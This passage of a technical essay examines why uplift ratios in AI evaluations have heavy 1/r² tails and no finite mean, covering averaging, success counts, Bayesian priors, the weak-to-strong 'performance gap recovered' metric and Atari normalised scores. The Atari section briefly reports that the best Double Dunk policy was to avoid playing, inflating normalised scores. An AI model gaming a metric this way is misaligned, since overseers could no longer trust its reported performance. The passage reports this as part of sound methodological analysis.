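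Negative correlation makes the tail heavier, because a low baseline then tends to come with a high treatment score. Negative correlation is natural in finance, where news that attracts buyers also puts off sellers. It can also arise in a trial if the analyst treats the pool of participants as fixed, because each strong participant randomly assigned to one group is then unavailable to the other. The effect on K is modest. At z = 2 with a treatment score of 0.40, K cannot exceed 0.54, whatever the correlation.

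### Perfect correlation and the one case without a tail

That limit of 0.54 belongs to ρ = −1, where a single source of noise pushes the two scores in exactly opposite directions. The general density formula breaks down there because it divides by √(1 − ρ²). Caginalp and Caginalp derive a much simpler one for this case:

f_R(r) = [(μ_Tσ_C + μ_Cσ_T)/√(2π)] · e^(−½((μ_C r − μ_T)/(σ_C r + σ_T))²) / (σ_C r + σ_T)².

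For large r, the fraction in the exponent tends to z and the denominator grows as σ_C²r². The tail is again K/r², with

K = f_C(0) · (μ_T + μ_Cσ_T/σ_C).

At ρ = +1 the plus sign becomes a minus, and K = f_C(0) · |μ_T − μ_Cσ_T/σ_C|, which is 0.32 in the running example. The two standard errors are equal in that example, so perfect correlation would make the absolute uplift exactly 0.30 in every repeat of the study. Wang points out that the variance of a paired difference can fall to zero in this way. But the ratio would be 1 + 0.30/C, which still has a heavy tail and no finite mean.

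The tail disappears only if ρ = 1 and the two true means are in the same proportion as the two standard errors. T is then a fixed multiple of C. For example, if the AI system exactly doubled whatever score the control group got, the ratio would be 2 however close the baseline came to zero. Cedilnik and colleagues exclude this case. For all other perfectly correlated scores, they find that the ratio has no expected value and that its density has two peaks and touches zero between them. Exact proportionality can't realistically be expected in an evaluation, because separate participants, answers and grading all add noise to one score that the other doesn't share.

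### A vanishing coefficient and a fixed exponent

As the baseline becomes more precise, the ratio must approach a normal variable, because dividing by a known constant only rescales the numerator. Caginalp and Caginalp confirm this limit for independent scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as the decay exponent diverging to minus infinity, which is misleading because the exponent stays at −2 for every positive σ_C while the coefficient goes to zero.

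If the true scores stay at 0.40 and 0.10 and only the baseline's standard error shrinks, K falls from 0.43 at a standard error of 0.05 to 0.0021 at 0.025 and 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ at 0.0125. In each case, doubling a sufficiently large r still divides the density by four. As the standard error shrinks, the tail starts further out and holds less probability, and it disappears only when the standard error is exactly zero.

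The confusion comes from the way the paper measures decay. It divides the logarithm of the density by the logarithm of r and takes the limit as r goes to infinity. For a density of K/r², that quotient is

−2 + ln K / ln r.

The second term does go to zero, but very slowly if K is tiny. With z = 5 in the first table, the quotient is about −3.6 at a ratio of 1,000 and −2.8 at a ratio of one million, even though at both ratios the density is already falling almost exactly as 1/r². If σ_C goes to zero while r stays fixed, ln K falls sharply, and so does the quotient. The same mistake is easy to make with simulated data. An analyst who judges the exponent by how small the density is, instead of how fast it falls, will wrongly conclude that a precise baseline gives the ratio a thin tail.

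### Subtracting 1, percentages and other rescalings

Many publications report relative improvement, R − 1, or convert it to a percentage. Neither subtracting 1 nor multiplying by 100 thins the tail. Subtracting 1 shifts the distribution left by one unit, so its density at a large x is K/(x + 1)², or approximately K/x². Multiplying by 100 then changes the coefficient to 100K. With K = 0.43, a study has roughly a 0.4% chance of reporting an improvement of more than 10,000%, which is equivalent to a ratio above 101.

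Changing the exponent requires a nonlinear transformation. *Price equations with symmetric supply/demand; implications for fat tails* (Caginalp and Caginalp, 2019) restates the 1/r² result for the whole ratio, without the restriction to positive scores, and derives how several transformations affect the positive tail. Raising R to a power q changes the exponent from −2 to −1 − 1/q, so squaring the ratio gives −1.5, a heavier tail, and taking its square root gives −3. The paper also proposes a symmetric measure, half the difference between R and 1/R, to treat supply and demand equally. Its exponent is still −2, because 1/R is negligible when R is large.

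Taking the logarithm has a much stronger effect. If the density of R falls as K/r², the density of ln R decays exponentially, as Ke^(−x). Extreme studies are just as common as before, but a ratio of 100 becomes 4.6 and a ratio of 10,000 becomes only 9.2, so a chance hundredfold increase in the ratio adds less than 5 to the reported number.

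## Why the mean does not exist and what happens to averages

The mean of a distribution adds up every possible value, weighted by how likely it is. For an uplift ratio with density K/x² in the tail, the values between a large starting point x₀ and a larger limit M contribute

∫ x · (K/x²) dx = K ∫ dx/x = K ln(M/x₀).

The logarithm grows slowly but without limit. In the running example (a treatment score of 0.40, a baseline of 0.10, independent standard errors of 0.05 and K = 0.43), ratios between 100 and 1,000 add 1.0 to the mean, and each later factor of ten, such as 1,000 to 10,000, adds another 1.0. Each band adds the same amount because its ratios are ten times rarer than those in the band before but ten times larger.

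### Undefined or infinite

The normal model allows negative baselines, so the ratio has a negative tail as heavy as its positive one. The positive half of the integral that defines the mean is therefore +∞ and the negative half is −∞, so their sum is undefined. Pillai and Meng (2015), in *An unexpected encounter with Cauchy and Lévy*, stress that having no mean is different from having an infinite one, and say that having no mean is harder to picture.

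One way to picture it is to cut off both tails and then move the cuts outwards. With cuts at −M and +M, the two tails nearly cancel, and the mean in the running example settles at 5.1. With cuts at −M and +10M, it settles at 6.1, because the extra stretch on the right always adds K ln 10. Any other answer is available by choosing the cuts to suit. (The true ratio is 4, which neither of these choices gives.)

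If an analyst throws out every study with a negative baseline, only the positive tail remains. The mean is then infinite.

The median (3.9 in the running example) and all other quantiles still exist, however heavy the tail is. *Protocol for the PINCER trial* describes the plan for a clinical trial of a pharmacist-led scheme to reduce medication errors. Its cost-effectiveness measure is also a ratio and may lack a finite mean, so the protocol specifies resampling the data at least 1,000 times and reporting percentiles.

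A mean also exists after capping, but its value depends on the cap. Suppose the analyst keeps only positive baselines and replaces any ratio above the cap with the cap. At z = 2, the mean is 6.2 with a cap of 100, 7.2 with a cap of 1,000 and 8.2 with a cap of 10,000. At z = 4, a tenfold increase in the cap changes the mean by only 0.0025, so a capped mean is a reasonable summary at z = 4 but a poor one at z = 2.

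Several authors restrict the denominator instead. Marsaglia assumes that it never falls more than four standard errors below its true value, and calls the resulting mean "practical". For z = 5 and a treatment score of 0.40, the formula gives 1.67, slightly above the true ratio of 1.6. The assumption keeps the denominator away from zero only if z is above 4, so it does not help at z = 2. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, allows "pseudo" values for the mean and variance only where the denominator varies little relative to its size. *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025), which divides counts after adding random noise to protect privacy, replaces any noisy denominator below 1 with 1. The remaining bias is a few percent of the true ratio and becomes negligible once the true count is large compared with the noise.

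### Averaging many ratios

Evaluators often calculate one ratio per task, per random seed or per participant, and then report the average. For ordinary quantities this is good practice, since an average of n independent values has a spread √n times smaller than one value. With heavy-tailed ratios it fails, for a reason that takes only a line of arithmetic. An average of n ratios exceeds a very large x if a single one of them exceeds about nx. Each has a chance of K/(nx) of doing so, and there are n of them, so

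P(average > x) ≈ n · K/(nx) = K/x.

The average has the same tail as one ratio. Adding ratios makes each outlier count for less but brings in proportionally more of them.

The middle of the average's distribution also stops narrowing as more ratios are added. If the ratios are independent and have equal positive and negative tails, this distribution approaches a Cauchy distribution with scale πK. A Cauchy distribution of scale s has tail coefficient s/π on both sides, which is why K must be the same for both tails. In the running example, the scale is 1.36 and the centre is 5.1, the value that symmetric cuts gave. Half of all single ratios lie between 2.9 and 5.8, while half of all averages of a very large number of ratios lie between 3.8 and 6.5. Averaging has therefore reduced the width of the middle half only from 2.9 to 2.7, and has moved it away from the true ratio.

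When only positive ratios are possible, the average also drifts upwards as the number of ratios grows, by about 1.0 for every tenfold increase in this example. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger result for an idealised case from insurance, in which losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution (a pure power law above some minimum) with an infinite mean. A weighted average of several such losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given threshold. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) states the result for a range of distributions that includes the 1/x² density. A single loss with exactly that density above 1 has a 10% chance of exceeding 10, while the average of two such losses has an 11.5% chance.

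That theorem depends on the whole distribution, not only its tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists other families it applies to, including some log-logistic and Burr distributions, but these results do not cover a ratio of normal scores, which has a hump in the middle. Averaging uplift ratios removes some of the ordinary scatter around that hump but cannot reduce the tail.

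If the tasks differ, the average's tail coefficient is the mean of the tasks' tail coefficients, so one task with a baseline near zero relative to its standard error can make the average of a large set unreliable. Suppose 20 tasks each have a treatment score of 0.40 and standard errors of 0.05. Nineteen have z = 5 and a true ratio of 1.6, and one has z = 1 and a true ratio of 8. The average of the true ratios is 1.9, but the reported average has about a 1% chance of exceeding 10, almost entirely because of the task with z = 1.

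A cap helps an average only if it applies often enough. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, multiply the number of observations by the chance that one of them exceeds the cap. Sums behave as though there were no cap if this product tends to zero as the sample grows, and they become normal if it tends to infinity. With a cap of ±100 in the running example, the product is about 0.09 for 10 ratios and 9 for 1,000. The average of 10 capped ratios therefore still behaves like an average of heavy-tailed ones, while the average of 1,000 is much closer to normal, with a standard error of about 0.4. For Pareto losses, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reaches the compatible conclusion that averaging still raises the value at any chosen percentile if the caps are high enough.

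### Ratios that share people, questions or a baseline

Ratios from the same evaluation are seldom independent, but Pillai and Meng proved that in one important case correlation does not affect the distribution of their average. In this case, the treatment scores and the baselines are two independent sets of normal variables with true means of zero, and both sets have the same variances and the same correlations. If each treatment score is divided by its own baseline, any weighted average of the ratios, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, is exactly a standard Cauchy variable. Drton and Xiao had proved this for two ratios and conjectured it for more after running simulations. Pillai (2016), in *Ratios and Cauchy Distribution*, later showed that the scores need not be normal, nor the two sets independent, if their joint distribution has a suitable rotational symmetry.

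Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Cauchy, Normal and Correlations versus Heavy Tails*, gave two counterexamples to Pillai and Meng's suggestion that heavy tails might overwhelm the dependence between the ratios. One makes a small change, dividing by the absolute value of each baseline. Each ratio is still a Cauchy variable, but for some correlations the weighted average isn't, because its density at zero is too high. The average's tail coefficient is still 1/π, the same as for a standard Cauchy variable. *Cauchy combination test* (2018) similarly finds that weighted sums of another class of dependent Cauchy variables keep a Cauchy tail but aren't necessarily Cauchy.

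All these results are for variables centred on zero. Evaluation scores aren't centred on zero, so the exact Cauchy law doesn't apply to their ratios. The argument about the tail still holds, because it depends only on two ratios rarely both being enormous.

The opposite extreme is common in model evaluations, where an evaluator might run the new system with ten seeds and divide all ten scores by the same baseline score. If that baseline is close to zero, all ten ratios are enormous. Their average equals the average treatment score divided by the baseline, so using ten seeds reduces the noise in the numerator but leaves K almost unchanged.

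### When the tail can be ignored

In the example, K is 0.000012 at z = 5, and one could fairly object that a tail with so little probability doesn't matter in practice. MathPages' *Ratio Populations* takes this view of a ratio whose numerator has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 12, and whose denominator has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. It gives a "pseudo mean" of 0.848 and neglects the Cauchy term "with a clear conscience".

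*Pre-limit Theorems and Their Applications* (Klebanov, 2014) generalizes the objection. Data are always finite and can't show whether a tail is truly heavy or just long and cut off somewhere. For moderate n, the middle of the distribution determines how sums behave, so a limit theorem about the far tail may apply only at sample sizes that no one will reach.

The objection can be settled by working out that sample size. If s is the spread of one ratio according to the usual error-propagation formula, the ordinary spread of an average is s/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The tail contributes a Cauchy spread of πK, which doesn't. The two are equal when

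n = (s/πK)².

Averaging works roughly as expected until n approaches this value, and well beyond it, adding more ratios does not improve the average. This rule of thumb is derived here from the two spreads and is not a published theorem. The table applies it to a treatment score of 0.40 with independent standard errors of 0.05.

| z | True ratio | Centre of the average | s | πK | n at which they meet |
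|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.0034 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.000037 | 100 million |

The objection is therefore right at z = 5, and for nearly any real evaluation at z = 4. In the MathPages example z is 5.5 and the rule gives about 15 billion ratios, so the confidence expressed there is justified. At z = 3, an average over a 100-task benchmark is already past the meeting point, and at z = 2 averaging hardly helps from the start.

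The rule is good only to an order of magnitude. The propagation formula leaves out moderately large ratios and so understates the ordinary spread. Correcting for this roughly doubles n at z = 3 and z = 4. But the tail is noticeable long before it dominates. Klebanov sums variables drawn 99% of the time from a well-behaved distribution and 1% of the time from a Cauchy distribution. The rule gives n = 10,000 for this mixture, but in Klebanov's plots the normalised sum is closest to normal at about n = 25 and visibly further away at 50 and 100. The difference is small at first. In a similar mixture with n = 50, no cumulative probability is wrong by more than about 1.4 percentage points. To keep the tail's contribution to at most a tenth of the ordinary spread, an analyst can divide the n in the table by 100, which leaves 280 ratios at z = 4 and less than one at z = 3.

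### Dividing once

The alternative is to average the scores in each arm first, then divide once. Pooling n pairs of scores this way multiplies the baseline precision by √n, and K falls exponentially with the square of that precision. Averaging n separate ratios does not change K.

| Pairs of scores | K, average of ratios | z of the pooled baseline | K, ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.43 |
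| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 4 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 6.3 | 0.00000002 |

The data are the same in both cases, and only the order of two operations differs.

Summing first and dividing once also reduces bias. Low baselines raise the ratio more than high ones lower it, so ratios are too high on average even where the heavy tail is negligible. Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011), in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis*, studied this bias in secondary ion mass spectrometry, which measures the ratio of two isotopes by counting ions over many short cycles. Analysts usually calculated a ratio for each cycle and averaged the ratios, and many believed that summing the counts first would give the same answer. If a cycle records X ions of the denominator isotope on average, the average of ratios is too high by a fraction of about 1/X, however many cycles there are. With n cycles, the ratio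 of summed counts is too high by only about 1/(nX). For 10 ions per cycle and 100 cycles, the two biases are 12% and 0.1% when the next term in their formula is included. Their simulations, with up to a billion artificial experiments per setting, closely matched the formulas.

They recommend a third estimator, due to Beale, when even the smaller bias matters. For independent arms, it multiplies the ratio of averages by 1/(1 + 1/ẑ²), where ẑ is the observed baseline divided by its standard error. With a known, fixed standard error σ_C, this turns T/C into TC/(C² + σ_C²), which stays bounded as C approaches zero. However, it shrinks the ratio heavily when the baseline is imprecise. In the running example, a study with a treatment score of 0.40 could never report a ratio above the true value of 4.

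If the true ratios differ between tasks, the ratio of average scores measures something different from the average ratio. Suppose AI access raises scores from 50% to 60% on one task and from 5% to 20% on another. The ratios are 1.2 and 4, and their average is 2.6. The ratio of averages is 80/55, or about 1.5, because it gives more weight to the task with the higher baseline. Someone who wants the typical multiplier per task can't simply use the ratio of averages instead, but could use the median of the task ratios, which exists even when the mean does not.

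### A simulation to try

Readers can run a short simulation to see that the mean does not settle. Each draw takes T from a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.05, takes C from one with mean 0.10 and the same standard deviation, and records T/C. After a million draws, readers can plot the mean and standard deviation of all the ratios so far against the number of draws, then repeat the simulation with a different random seed.

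The running mean drifts smoothly for long stretches and then jumps. At draw n, it jumps by at least 1 only if the ratio is about n or larger in absolute value, which has probability 2K/n, counting both tails. Adding these probabilities from any large n to 10n gives 2K ln 10, so on average two such jumps occur in every tenfold increase in the number of draws, however long the simulation runs. The gaps between jumps lengthen in proportion to n, and a long gap looks like convergence. Someone who extends the run from 10,000 to 20,000 draws to check the result has a 55% chance of seeing no jump of that size.

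The standard deviation is worse because it keeps growing with the number of draws, n. Its typical value is about 1.6√n, or 160 after 10,000 draws and 1,600 after a million. Software that divides it by √n to get a standard error for the mean will therefore typically report about 1.6, however many draws there are. A few outliers produce most of the growth. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) shows the same dominance by large values for heavier tails, such as 1/x^(3/2), where the largest value grows as fast as the whole sum. The median soon settles at 3.9.

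Raising the mean of C to 0.20, so that z = 4, makes the failure much easier to miss. The running mean stays near 2.2. The standard deviation still grows without limit, but slowly at first. It is typically about 0.9 after 10,000 draws, 1.5 after 100,000 and 4 after a million. About one in five runs of 100,000 draws contains a ratio beyond ±1,000, which moves the mean by only about 0.01 but pushes the standard deviation above 3.

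The last comparison sets the mean of C back to 0.10, averages the draws of T and C in blocks of ten, and divides once per block. The running mean settles near 4.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The ratio still has no mean in theory, but at z = 6.3 no simulation of practical length will show this.

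## Which real evaluation scores produce the heavy tail

The results so far are for a normally distributed baseline, but real scores aren't normally distributed near zero. Exam marks can't be negative, and success rates change in steps. With a true success rate of 5% and 100 right-or-wrong answers per control group, 1.1% of groups would score below zero under the normal model and others would score between zero and one correct answer, both of which are impossible.

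The noise in a success rate p also shrinks as p approaches zero, because the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). If a harder task halves a small baseline, z falls by only about 30%, whereas it would halve if the standard error were fixed. The normal model describes the middle of most score distributions well, but it is least reliable near zero, which is where the tail of the ratio comes from.

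### The density of the baseline near zero

Suppose the baseline can't be negative and its density near zero is approximately h·c^(a−1), where h and a are positive constants. If a = 1, the density levels off at a positive height. If a is larger, the density falls to zero, and if a is smaller, it rises without limit. For a treatment score independent of the baseline, the substitution u = rc that produced the K/r² tail now gives

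f_R(r) ≈ h · E[T^a] / r^(a+1).

With a = 1 this is K/r² again. The mean of R is finite only if a exceeds 1, and the variance only if a exceeds 2.

Discarding the negative values of a normally distributed baseline leaves the tail exponent a at 1, because the values just above zero remain. A floor above zero does help, because if the baseline can't fall below 0.02 and the treatment score can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 50.

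If n independent, non-negative scores each have exponent a, their mean has exponent na, because the mean is tiny only when all n scores are tiny. For four people whose scores each have a = 1, the ratio's density therefore falls as 1/r⁵. However, on a finely graded test where many people score exactly zero, the mean can be tiny because one person earned a little credit and everyone else earned none, which brings a back to 1.

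The next table compares four kinds of baseline, all with a mean of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.05, so z is 2 for all of them. The treatment score is fixed at 0.40. The exponential distribution is skewed and densest at zero, and a log-normal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed.

| | Normal | Mean of four exponential scores | 36 right-or-wrong answers | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
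| Ratio above 10 | 9.2% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Ratio above 20 | 3.2% | 0.9% | none | 0.08% |
| Ratio above 100 | 0.47% | 0.0024% | none | 1 in 40 billion |
| Negative or zero baseline | 2.3% | none | 2.3% | none |

The first three columns give nearly the same probability of a ratio above 10, which is 2.5 times the true ratio. For ratios above 100, the normal model gives a probability about 200 times that for exponential scores, and right-or-wrong answers produce no finite ratios that large. Two baselines with the same mean and standard error can therefore have very different far tails, so z alone doesn't determine a study's far tail.

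### Success counts

If a control group gives n independent answers, each with probability p of being right, the probability that none are right is (1 − p)^n. With a 5% success rate, that probability is 60% for 10 answers and 36% for 20. When the control group gets none right, the ratio of success rates is infinite if the treatment group got any right and undefined if it didn't. The ratio therefore has no finite mean, because of division by zero rather than a heavy tail.

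If at least one of the n people in the control group succeeds, the baseline is at least 1/n and the ratio is at most n. A trial with 10 people in each arm therefore can't produce a finite ratio above 10×.

This limit keeps the remaining ratios finite but doesn't make them accurate. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the control group and 40% for the treatment group, so the true ratio is 8×, and the treatment group scores exactly 40%. With 10 control participants, one success gives a ratio of 4× and two give 2×. The average over all control groups with at least one success is about 3.6×. An analyst who drops the zeros would understate the ratio by more than half on average, because every remaining baseline is at least 10%.

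Zeros are also common when analysts divide question by question. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two small open models by running each version ten times on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama 3 had an overall accuracy of 37% and Qwen 2.5 had 45%, but Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong in all ten runs and Qwen 2.5 got 953 wrong. Nearly half of the question-level ratios would therefore have had a denominator of zero.

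Cacioli used differences instead of ratios, and left out questions that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both always got right or both always got wrong. Llama 3 answered 454 of the remaining questions correctly at most 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of these and worse on none. Part of this is regression towards the mean, since a score near zero has little room to fall. An average of question-level ratios would give these questions the most weight.

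### Added constants

A common fix is to add a constant to every count before dividing. If 4 of 10 people succeed with the AI system and 0 of 10 succeed without it, the ratio depends almost entirely on the constant.

| Added to each count | 4/10 against 0/10 | 4/10 against 1/10 | 40/100 against 10/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | 2.5× | 3.7× |
| 0.5 | 9× | 3× | 3.9× |
| 0.1 | 41× | 3.7× | 4.0× |

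The denominator can never be smaller than the constant, so the ratio always has a finite mean. But when the control count is zero, the constant is the whole denominator, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ratio from 9× to 41× with no change in the data. With ten control successes, the choice of constant hardly matters, but the study could also have omitted it.

### Posterior distributions

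A Bayesian analysis avoids dividing by an observed zero because it describes the true rates, which are unknown but not exactly zero. It updates a prior distribution with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The posterior of R describes the uncertainty that remains about the true ratio after one study. The near-zero test applies to this posterior as well as to the distributions considered so far, which describe how the measured ratio varies between repeats.

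A flat prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n control answers, the posterior density of the true control rate is proportional to

c^s · (1 − c)^(n−s).

Near zero this behaves like c^s, so a = s + 1. With no control successes, a is 1 and the posterior mean of R is infinite. With one success, a is 2, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. With two, both are finite.

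The size of the control group doesn't affect these results. The posterior mean is infinite after 0 successes in 10 answers and also after 0 in 10,000, because zero successes never rule out true rates arbitrarily close to zero.

If the treatment group has 4 successes in 10 and the control group has 0 in 10, flat priors on both rates give a posterior median ratio of about 6.6 and a 4.5% probability that the true ratio is above 100. If the control group has 1 success instead, that probability falls to about 0.1%, and the posterior mean of the ratio is 4.6.

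The prior matters here in the same way as the added constant. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, which lowers a by one half. With no control successes, the posterior density of R then falls as 1/r^1.5, more slowly than in the normal case. A prior whose own exponent near zero is above 1 guarantees a finite mean whatever the data, but an analyst who uses one has largely decided in advance how big the ratio can be.

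### Normal models on the log-odds scale

Many statistical models of success rates work with the log-odds, L = ln(C/(1 − C)), which can take any value from −∞ to ∞. If L is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then 1/C = 1 + e^(−L), and

E[1/C] = 1 + e^(−m + s²/2).

The density of C falls faster than any power of c as c approaches zero, so if the treatment score is bounded, the ratio's mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

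Even a finite mean can be a poor summary of the ratio, because it can be far above the median. With a treatment score of 40% and a median baseline of 5%, the median ratio is 8. The mean ratio is 8.8 if s is 0.46, which is roughly the value for 5 correct answers out of 100. The mean rises to 13 if s is about 1.03, the value for 1 correct answer out of 20, and to 57 if s is 2. A control group with no successes has observed log-odds of minus infinity, so the analyst again needs a prior or an added constant.

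### Times and compute costs

A speed-up is usually the time a task takes without the AI system divided by the time it takes with it, so the treatment arm is in the denominator. Completion times have a floor because people need time to read the task and enter an answer. If that takes at least two minutes and the average time without AI is an hour, the speed-up can't exceed 30×.

Hard tasks are less likely to produce a near-zero baseline when the score is completion time, because they lower success rates but lengthen times. If the standard deviation of individual times equals their mean, the average over 20 people is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. Compute use is similar, since every run of a model requires some computation.

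Some calculations remove this protection. Cost per solved task divides by a success count, which can be zero. Subtracting a fixed overhead from every measured time removes the floor and may leave net times close to zero.

### Dividing by a gap between two models

A difference between two scores can be zero or negative even when both scores are high, so a metric that divides by such a difference comes closest to the case of a normally distributed denominator.

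One such metric is "performance gap recovered" (PGR), from a line of research on whether weak supervisors can train stronger AI systems. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, then trained a large model on the labels that the small one produced. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The metric is

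PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. If the weak score and the ceiling happen to be equal, the numerator will generally not be zero, so K isn't zero either.

The relevant baseline precision, z, is the true gap divided by its standard error. Wang's rule of thumb is that, on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores on the same questions has about the same standard error as one model's score. Burns and colleagues tested their chess models on 5,000 puzzles, so the rule gives a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. At 0.7 points, a true gap of 3.5 points would have z = 5. With 1,000 questions and scores near 12%, the standard error is about 1 point. If the true gap were also 1 point, about one in six repeats of the evaluation would produce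 a measured gap of zero or less.

Gaps that small do occur. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) tested several pairs of open models on four benchmarks. The table shows its results for plain weak-to-strong training with Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B. The last column gives the PGR calculated from the rounded scores.

| Benchmark | Weak | Ceiling | Weak-to-strong | PGR from the formula |
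|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.579 | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.092 | −2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.866 | 9 |
| ETHICS | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.669 | 8 |

On HellaSwag and ETHICS, the supervisor beat the ceiling, so the gap was negative. A student that scored 22.5 points below its supervisor on ETHICS would appear to have recovered the gap eight times over. The paper calls PGR invalid in such cases and leaves the cells blank. This is sensible for a reader of the table, but it discards negative baselines while keeping small positive gaps such as the one on GSM8K. There, the best of the paper's own methods scored 0.124 and had a PGR of 0.85. A range of 3.2 points in accuracy became a range of 3.3 in PGR, where 1 is supposed to mean complete success.

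For a single pair of models on a single benchmark, every method shares the same denominator, so PGR ranks the methods in the same order as accuracy if the gap is positive and in reverse order if it is negative. Problems arise when researchers compare or average PGRs across pairs and benchmarks. Burns and colleagues summarised their 22 language tasks by the median, which limits the influence of any one small gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models "do not provide meaningful insights" and relied on test accuracy in its main results.

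*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the formula unchanged, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports its main result as a PGR. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and a group of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days. Both figures are for the same pair of models, so a small denominator can't explain the difference between them, though it would affect how many points of accuracy the improvement represents.

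### Normalised game scores

Researchers who train AI systems to play video games met this problem earlier, because each game has its own scoring scale. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a test suite of Atari 2600 games and tried several ways to put the scores on a common scale. One was to divide by the absolute value of the average score of an agent that presses buttons at random. On Freeway, where the random agent scores close to zero, this turned scores of 10 to 20 into thousands.

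Later reference tables show that a tiny difference in the baseline can change such a ratio. *Atari-5* (2022) lists the random score on Freeway as 0.01, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists it as 0.0. An agent that scores 15 would have a ratio of 1,500 with the first value and an undefined ratio with the second.

Bellemare and colleagues also tried dividing each score by the range of scores from a set of simple baseline agents. On Zaxxon the baseline scores ranged from 0 to 2, while a learning method called LSH scored 3,365. LSH's normalised score was therefore about 1,700, which added more than 30 to its average over all the games. Zaxxon alone made LSH look far better than its rivals on that average, and using the median instead removed the effect.

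The usual measure today is the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) gives as

(agent − random) / (human − random).

This works well on Freeway, where the human reference score is 29.6, but badly on Double Dunk. *Atari-5* lists Double Dunk scores of −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for a human, a gap of only 2.15 points. An agent that scored zero would have a human-normalised score of 8.6. Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy on this game was essentially to refuse to play, which avoids losing points, so an agent could look far better than a human without playing.

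The human and random scores are normally fixed numbers copied from earlier publications. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, for example, takes both from earlier work. The denominator is then a constant, so repeating the agent's evaluation can't produce a 1/r² tail. A small denominator still magnifies the noise in the agent's score, and any error in the original human score affects every later comparison that uses it.

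Users of the Atari benchmark have mostly responded by changing how they combine scores across games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* uses the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes capped scores. It also criticizes the median, because developers can raise it by tuning their systems for the games near the middle while the mean stays poor.

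*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changes the denominator. To compare a new agent with an older one, it divides their difference by

max(older agent, human) − random.

A weak older agent can't make the denominator smaller than the gap between the human and random scores. But that gap is small in Double Dunk, so the ratio can still be very large there.

### Relative error in near-zero cells

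Dividing by a small score can also distort measures of noise. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 reasoning strategies on one language model, and one simple prompting method on 12 models. It ran each combination 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, and used two measures of how much the scores varied between runs.

Their relative error is the average distance between a run's score and the mean score, divided by that mean plus a small constant. Their run noise is the variance of the scores after rescaling by the spread of all scores on the task, so it doesn't divide by the system's own mean. They sorted the cells, each a combination of one system and one task, by score. Relative error was about 95 times run noise in the seven model cells scoring below 0.05, and about 112 times in the seven strategy cells below that score. In the higher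 score bands, it was between 0.9 and 3.3 times run noise. Near-zero cells on the arithmetic puzzles and the sonnets also changed which systems ranked as the most unstable.

The figures of 95 and 112 overstate the effect of the small denominator. Relative error grows in proportion to the scatter between runs, while run noise grows with the square of that scatter, so less scatter raises the quotient even if the mean stays the same. If the scatter follows the p(1 − p) formula, lowering a score from 0.32 to 0.02 multiplies the quotient by about 53. The smaller mean contributes a factor of 16 and the smaller scatter a factor of 3.3.

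Relative error also can't exceed 1.93 for 30 non-negative scores, a limit it reaches when one run scores above zero and the other 29 score zero. ReasonBENCH is therefore good evidence that small denominators inflate relative measures in real evaluations, but it isn't evidence of a 1/r² tail.

### Which metrics inherit the tail

| Denominator | Behaviour near zero | Tail of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
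| Difference between two continuous scores, measured afresh in each study | Positive density on both sides of zero | Exactly 1/r² |
| True success rate, with a flat prior and no control successes | Positive density just above zero | Exactly 1/r² |
| Difference between two accuracies on N questions, as in PGR | Steps of 1/N, including zero and negative values | Close to 1/r² over a range, with no finite value above N |
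| Success rate from n answers | Steps of 1/n, including zero | Similar to the normal case over a short range, with no finite value above n |
| Average of several graded, non-negative scores | Density usually falls to zero | Similar to the normal case over a short range, then thinner |
| Success rate that is normal on the log-odds scale | Density falls faster than any power | No 1/r² tail |
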